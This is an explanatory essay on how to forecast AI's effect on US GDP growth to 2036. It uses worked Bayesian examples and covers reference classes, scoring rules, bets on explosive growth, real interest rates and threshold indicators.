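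In their November update for the AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the shortest timeline gave this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 now range from 35 to 65 percent. This is a harder test than the institute's, but they expect AI to pass it about 20 years earlier.

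If the institute's experts are right, people will still be better than AI at some kinds of office work in 2036, whereas if Lifland and colleagues are right, firms will by then have had eight or nine years to use AI that is better than any expert. Cunningham's view of the disagreement fits these two groups better than it fits the economists in the survey, many of whom would expect fairly ordinary growth on either timeline.

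### Why debate has changed few minds

Researchers have tried to bring the two sides together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. They could earn rewards by predicting the other group's answers, which gave them a reason to understand its best arguments. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' median fell from 5 to 2.5 percent while the AI experts' stayed at 25 percent. The experts' median therefore went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

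Participants had dozens of other questions to answer, so they may not have thought hard enough about this one. The institute therefore ran a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed about AI. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months on the arguments and had to summarise the other side's case in a way that side accepted. Their forecasts did not converge either.

The essay is evidently by Matt Clancy, since its author calls himself a sceptic and recalls taking part in the magazine's 2023 debate between Clancy and Besiroglu. He thinks the debates fail because the arguments on both sides are weak. For instance, Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, which gives readers little reason to change their minds. People therefore keep their starting beliefs, which he thinks come from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of it about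 AI.

People who start with different estimates can respond correctly to the same evidence and end up further apart. Suppose both groups hear an argument that is twice as likely to look convincing if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Someone who starts at 5 percent should move to 9.5 percent, and someone who starts at 25 percent should move to 40 percent, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to about 30. Moving a superforecaster from 2.5 to 25 percent would take evidence that is 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. An economic model can't provide evidence that strong if its result depends on assumptions that the two sides dispute.

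Clancy convincingly explains why people fail to persuade each other, and the explanation is compatible with the survey. People who have known only steady growth tend to expect slow adoption and persistent bottlenecks, so they forecast a small effect even from very capable AI. But this doesn't make all starting beliefs equally reasonable. Sceptics can cite a century and a half of 2 percent growth as evidence, and their opponents the acceleration before it, so each side can still check whether it has good reasons for its choice of reference class.

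New data have changed forecasters' minds more than debate has. Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines sharply within three months, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. But that was evidence about AI's progress, and the economists' overall growth forecast was the same in both surveys. Data on growth itself, or on how much of the economy's work AI is doing, would be most likely to change that forecast.

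## How to weigh a ten-year forecast

Two people can reason correctly from the same data and still disagree about a ten-year forecast because they started from different probabilities. They can find out where they disagree by following the same steps in the same order. First they fix a measurable outcome and a date. Then they choose several reference classes, turn these into starting probabilities, update on the evidence, and report the whole distribution instead of a single number.

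### Fixing the outcome

EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports a survey in which roughly four in five people in every group expected little about the world to change by the end of 2030. The forecast is hard to check in that form, because people could call it correct whether the economy grew 2 percent a year or 4.

A forecast can also mislead if readers miss a condition it depends on. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), Gad Levanon expects US GDP to grow by 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession. Suppose a recession has a 50 percent chance and would lower average growth by one point. Allowing for that risk would lower his forecast to 2.5 to 3.5 percent, and only this lower range is comparable with forecasts that allow for recessions.

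The example below uses three possible outcomes for average yearly growth in US real GDP per person, in the official series, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036. Growth of 2 percent a year, which stands for anything below about 3 percent, would make people 22 percent richer over the decade. Growth of 4.5 percent would make them 55 percent richer. Growth of 10 percent, which stands for anything above about 7 percent, would make them 2.6 times as rich. The probabilities are illustrative, and a real forecast should use more than three outcomes, including a decade of stagnation.

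### The reference-class problem

If AI is like most new technologies, it will have no visible effect on national growth. If it is like electricity or computers, it may add about a percentage point a year for a decade or so. If it is like the Industrial Revolution, growth could multiply. AI belongs to all three classes, and no statistical rule can determine which one to base a forecast on.

Clancy and Besiroglu argued about this. Besiroglu considers accelerating growth close to a historical norm, since farming societies after the Neolithic Revolution probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers had, and industrial societies grew faster again. Clancy accepts that history but points out that people don't usually attribute those accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence. He adds that the effects of electricity, modern chemistry and computers are nearly impossible to see on a chart of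 US growth. Besiroglu replies that none of these could fully replace human labour. That is a good reason to give these technologies less weight, but it leaves him without a base rate, because no past technology has replaced human labour in general.

The Industrial Revolution is also better evidence about the size of a change than about its speed. In Jones's figures, growth in income per person rose about eightfold after 1820, but the faster rate is an average over 80 years, so someone who lived through any ten of those years may have noticed little.

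Growth per person didn't reach 4 percent a year in any of the six decades from 1960 to 2020. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a short record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that a record without successes doesn't imply a probability of zero. Here it gives (0 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 12.5 percent, for the next decade.

Instead of choosing one class, a forecaster can give each a weight.

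| Reference class | Weight | About 2% a year | About 4.5% | About 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new technologies | 50% | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Electricity and computers | 35% | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Industrial Revolution | 15% | 42% | 48% | 10% |
| Weighted average | | 85% | 13% | 2% |

The faster outcomes get 15 percent in total, close to the result of Laplace's rule. A second forecaster starts with 40, 40 and 20 percent. With the probabilities in this table, even someone who gave all the weight to the Industrial Revolution would put only 10 percent on the fastest outcome. The second forecaster must therefore think AI could change the economy faster than anything in the historical record, and that belief has to rest on theory.

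### Updating on the evidence

Bayes' rule is a way to update the starting probabilities using evidence. The forecaster multiplies each outcome's probability by how likely the evidence would be if that outcome were going to happen, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

| | About 2% a year | About 4.5% | About 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 85% | 13% | 2% |
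| Chance of fast progress in AI's capabilities by now | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Chance of weak productivity effects so far | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| All three multiplied | 0.272 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Updated probability | 82% | 16% | 2% |

The same evidence moves the second forecaster from 40, 40 and 20 percent to 37, 48 and 15. The two forecasters were 45 percentage points apart on the chance of ordinary growth before the update, and they still are. The two pieces of evidence nearly cancel out, since together they are only 1.3 times as likely before a decade of 4.5 percent growth as before an ordinary one. The evidence would have to favour faster growth by 6.5 to 1 for the first forecaster to consider those two outcomes equally likely. So Clancy's view that starting beliefs keep the two sides apart holds even when both reason perfectly.

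The first forecaster's median is 2 percent a year, which is a status quo forecast. The mean is 2.5 percent, because the faster outcomes raise it. Over the decade, income rises 22 percent at the median and 30 percent at the mean. Someone who reports only the median leaves out an 18 percent chance that growth will be faster than in any decade since 1960. A household planning its savings might reasonably ignore that chance, but a government should take it into account when deciding whether to prepare for mass changes of occupation.

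The most disputable number in the table is 0.4, the chance of seeing fast capability progress if the coming decade turns out to be ordinary. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to improve quickly while the economy changes slowly, which supports a higher figure. If it is 0.7, the same as the figure for a decade of 4.5 percent growth, the first forecaster ends at 89, 10 and 1 percent.

### When the evidence overlaps

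Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know the outcome. They probably aren't, because if AI had improved little since 2022, it could hardly have raised productivity.

If slow progress always means weak productivity effects, the chance of what happened, fast progress with weak effects, is the chance of weak effects minus the chance of slow progress. In the 2 percent case, that is 0.8 minus 0.6, or 0.2. The same subtraction gives 0.3 for the middle outcome and 0.2 for the fastest. All three are well below the products used before (0.32, 0.42 and 0.27), but by similar proportions, so the forecasters' probabilities barely change. The first forecaster ends at 80, 18 and 2 percent and the second at 33, 50 and 17.

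The answer changes more if the overlap is strong for one outcome and weak for another. Different assumptions about overlap can put the first forecaster's chance of ordinary growth anywhere from 67 to 89 percent, even if every likelihood in the table stays the same, so a forecast of "82 percent" is much less precise than it looks.

Counting one development several times distorts a forecast more. If the first forecaster treated record scores on four benchmarks as four independent signs of fast progress, the forecaster's probabilities would become 43, 47 and 10 percent, with a median of 4.5 percent growth. Treating normal GDP, productivity and employment as three separate signs of weak effects would raise the probability of ordinary growth to 90 percent.

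### When "nothing ever happens" is a sound rule

People who follow forecasting often say that "nothing ever happens". This is a good rule for dramatic events with a deadline, especially when several things must go right first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes forecasts of whether Americans will have half as many colds and other respiratory infections by 2040, as some philanthropists hope. Two AI forecasting systems put the chance at 7 and 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster put it at 5 to 10 percent. More than 200 viruses cause colds, the treatments would have to pass trials, and enough people would have to use them against a mild illness. If four independent steps each have a 50 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all four succeed is about 6 percent.

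Predicting no change fails when change is already under way. The International Energy Agency assumed for years that solar installations would stop growing, which amounted to forecasting a sudden break in the trend. The rule also fails when any one of many events would count as change. If each of 20 unrelated upheavals has a 2 percent chance of happening within the decade, the chance of at least one is 33 percent. The rule is also less reliable over longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues found that it did as well as specialists' forecasts over five years, but worse over ten or more.

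Recent forecasts have often underestimated AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. By the end of November, it had solved two. Events with a 5 percent chance sometimes happen, but many earlier forecasts missed in the same direction.

Status quo bias means giving the present state of affairs more weight than the evidence supports. A forecaster can reasonably start with an 85 percent chance of ordinary growth if that figure comes from a fair reading of past decades, but is biased if they keep it whatever happens.

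### Allowing for forecasters' incentives

Heads of AI companies benefit when investors expect enormous change. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) admits that companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI, and warns against spending too much time "talking your book". Other forecasters have interests too. An academic may lose more standing by predicting a boom that never comes than by missing one that all their colleagues also missed, and a newsletter writer may gain readers by making extreme forecasts in either direction.

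One way to allow for this is to ask how likely the person would be to make the same forecast if it were wrong. Suppose a company head would predict fast growth with a probability of 0.9 if it were coming and 0.7 if it weren't. That prediction is weak evidence, and should raise the first forecaster's 18 percent for faster growth only to 22 percent. If a cautious economist would make the same prediction with a probability of 0.5 if fast growth were coming and 0.1 if it weren't, it should raise the 18 percent to 52. For the same reason, an AI executive who expects slow adoption deserves particular attention.

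Forecasters can also be sincerely wrong. Moll and Imas mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth models, but they mainly attribute exaggerated growth forecasts to people extrapolating from their own surroundings. A programmer whose job has changed completely in two years may assume that the rest of the economy is changing as fast. Someone who works in a hospital or a ministry where little has changed may make the opposite mistake.

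### Scoring rules and short-run accuracy

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. For example, one forecaster might give an 18 percent chance that growth per person will average more than 3 percent a year over the decade, and another might give 63 percent. If growth averages 3 percent or less, their Brier scores are 0.18² ≈ 0.03 and 0.63² ≈ 0.40 (lower is better). If it averages more than 3 percent, the scores are 0.82² ≈ 0.67 and 0.37² ≈ 0.14.

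Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is 18 percent, someone who reports 18 percent can expect an average score of 0.148, while someone who rounds it down to zero can expect 0.18. The Brier score is less useful for very unlikely outcomes. If growth averages 10 percent, a forecaster who gave that a 2 percent chance scores 0.96, and one who called it impossible scores 1. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, gives the second forecaster an infinite penalty.

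A whole decade provides only one result. The first forecaster gave ordinary growth 2.2 times the probability that the second did, so if growth is ordinary, someone who trusted both equally in 2026 should be about 69 percent confident in the first by 2036. People therefore look at questions that resolve sooner.

AI systems now do about as well as the best people on such questions. Always answering 50 percent gives a Brier score of 0.25. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on their test, ForecastBench, when superforecasters were still ahead. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that the gap had probably closed. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions,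 fairly objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. A live contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems there by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance.

Like the superforecasters' own record, this accuracy is a sign of careful judgement, but it doesn't show that a forecaster knows which reference class fits AI. Most of the economic questions are also conditional, such as "if AI can do this, what will happen to growth?" Alexander reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. To test whether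 AI can predict the effect of a single change, researchers are now using a computer strategy game in which they can replay the same history with one decision altered.

People with good records on AI face a similar limit. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the technical forecasts in Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, mostly held up, while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Agreement between forecasters is also weak confirmation. The two AI systems and the superforecaster who gave similar answers about colds had much the same evidence, and nobody will know who was right until 2040.

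### A bet on 15 percent growth

Bets give forecasters a reason to be careful. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, an agreement from August 2026, puts $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its peak as of a year earlier. Because growth is measured from that peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

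At odds of 4 to 1, someone who thinks the chance is above 20 percent would expect to gain by taking MacAskill's side of the bet, and someone who thinks it is lower would expect to gain by taking Moll's. The "implied probability" of 20 percent in the agreement is only this break-even point. MacAskill could put the chance at 60 percent and Moll at 1 percent, and both would still have reason to accept the bet.

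Money may also be worth less to the winners if growth is explosive. Suppose everyone's income has doubled by the time MacAskill's side wins, and an extra dollar matters half as much to them. The four dollars they win for each dollar staked are then worth only two, so the bet is worth taking only if they think their chance of winning is above 33 percent. So optimists who turn down bets at odds matching their stated probabilities may still be sincere.

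A win for either side could also give a misleading picture of the decade. MacAskill's side would win if growth were 15 percent in one year and 2 percent in the other nine, which averages only 3.2 percent a year. If growth were a steady 10 percent from 2027 on, people would be almost twice as rich by the end of 2033, but Moll would still win.

An earlier bet, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, handles some of these problems differently. Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders staked shares in a stock index fund on whether world output would rise 30 percent above its previous peak in a single year by 2043. A similar rise in energy use would also count. The stakes stay invested for 20 years, and the energy clause covers growth that GDP might miss. Such terms are hard to write. Bet On It's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the example of an economy in which AI systems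 produce huge amounts for their own purposes and official statistics leave out that output.

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls a bet "a tax on bullshit", but describes both sides here as sincere and favors Moll's. By November, EconoTimes was reporting stakes of $80,000 against $20,000 and also naming the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Robin Hanson. Its report may describe further bets on the same terms, or it may be a confused account of the first one.

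### What interest rates can reveal

Bond markets involve far more money than any public bet. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. With fewer savings available, borrowers have to pay more. A standard formula expresses the part about growth:

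real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth

Here γ measures how quickly extra income loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, each extra percentage point of growth that people are sure of raises the rate by about a point.

Real interest rates have risen a lot since May 2023. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) used the 30-year rate, then 1.6 percent, as evidence against early AGI. By August 2026, the US government was paying almost 3 percent above inflation on 30-year bonds, the most in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports a ten-year rate of 2.92 percent on 16 November.

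Much of the rise in long-term rates may come from heavy borrowing and have nothing to do with expected growth. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, while the US government's deficit was around 6 percent of GDP. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames the deficit, because long-term rates hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. This evidence is useful, but it covers only one week.

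In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says he thinks interest rates show that markets don't expect growth of 10 to 30 percent soon, but that nobody could reliably detect an expectation of 5 percent. The example supports him. If γ is 1, certainty of 10 percent growth would raise the ten-year rate by about 7.5 points compared with certainty of 2 percent. But the first forecaster's updated probabilities would raise it by only half a point, and the second's by two points. A rate of 2.9 percent is compatible with both forecasts, depending on what the rate would have been without AI. The ten-year rate also moved by 0.3 points in the ten days before 16 November, which is more than half the effect of the first forecaster's probabilities.

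Even the direction of AI's effect on interest rates is uncertain. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US bonds around 30 major model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases that led forecasters on Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. In the simplest model, this means investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or thought that extinction or limitless abundance had become less likely. Rates could also have fallen because investors expected AI to shift income to wealthy people, who save more of it, or to improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

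Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If models like this are right, even Halperin's limited conclusion is unreliable. A cautious forecaster might assume that today's rates are half as likely to occur before a decade of 10 percent growth as before either of the other two outcomes. That would cut the second forecaster's probability of 10 percent growth from 15 to 8 percent and barely change the first forecaster's estimates.

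### Early indicators with thresholds

A good early indicator is a result that is likely under one forecast and unlikely under another. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such results in a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. They asked how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, so that a two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert said 20 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the answers would be 20.5 and 18 percent, which would remove most of the disagreement. If AI beat people at day-long research tasks, the forecasts would change little, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

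The survey was small, but it also found a limit to such indicators. Superforecasters gave a chance below 0.5 percent to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, while experts gave each more than 18 percent. Assuming AI progress three or even ten times faster did not close that gap, so forecasters who disagree about the economy need economic indicators too.

The thresholds below are suggestions based on the scenarios and historical rates discussed earlier. Crossing one would be evidence of unusually fast growth to come.

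| Indicator | Latest value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work done with AI | 1.4% in mid-2026 | 12% by 2030 |
| Growth in US output per hour | 2.4% over the past year | 3.3% a year over three years, the average for 1948–1973 |
| Productivity in the industries most exposed to AI | No clear break with earlier trends | 4% above the earlier trend by the end of 2028 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $100 billion in July 2026 | $800 billion by July 2029 |
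| Speed of AI progress compared with the past | About twofold at one company | Threefold for two years |

The share of work done with AI is probably the most useful of these, because the two sides disagree most about that step and the share could change well before GDP does. It is also hard to measure, so forecasters should agree on a survey and a definition beforehand. Suppose the chance of the share reaching 12 percent by 2030 is 0.1 if growth averages 2 percent, 0.6 if it averages 4.5 percent, and 0.9 if it averages 10 percent. The table shows what each forecaster should then believe, if this evidence is independent of the earlier evidence.

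| Probability of 2%, 4.5% and 10% growth | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 82, 16, 2 | 37, 48, 15 |
| If AI does 12% of the work by 2030 | 42, 51, 7 | 8, 62, 30 |
| If it does not | 92, 8, 0 | 61, 36, 3 |

The two forecasters end up with the same median in both cases, 4.5 percent if AI reaches the threshold and 2 percent if it doesn't. They would still disagree about the chance of 10 percent growth, but by 2030 a single well-chosen measurement could do more to align their forecasts than all the evidence they have now.
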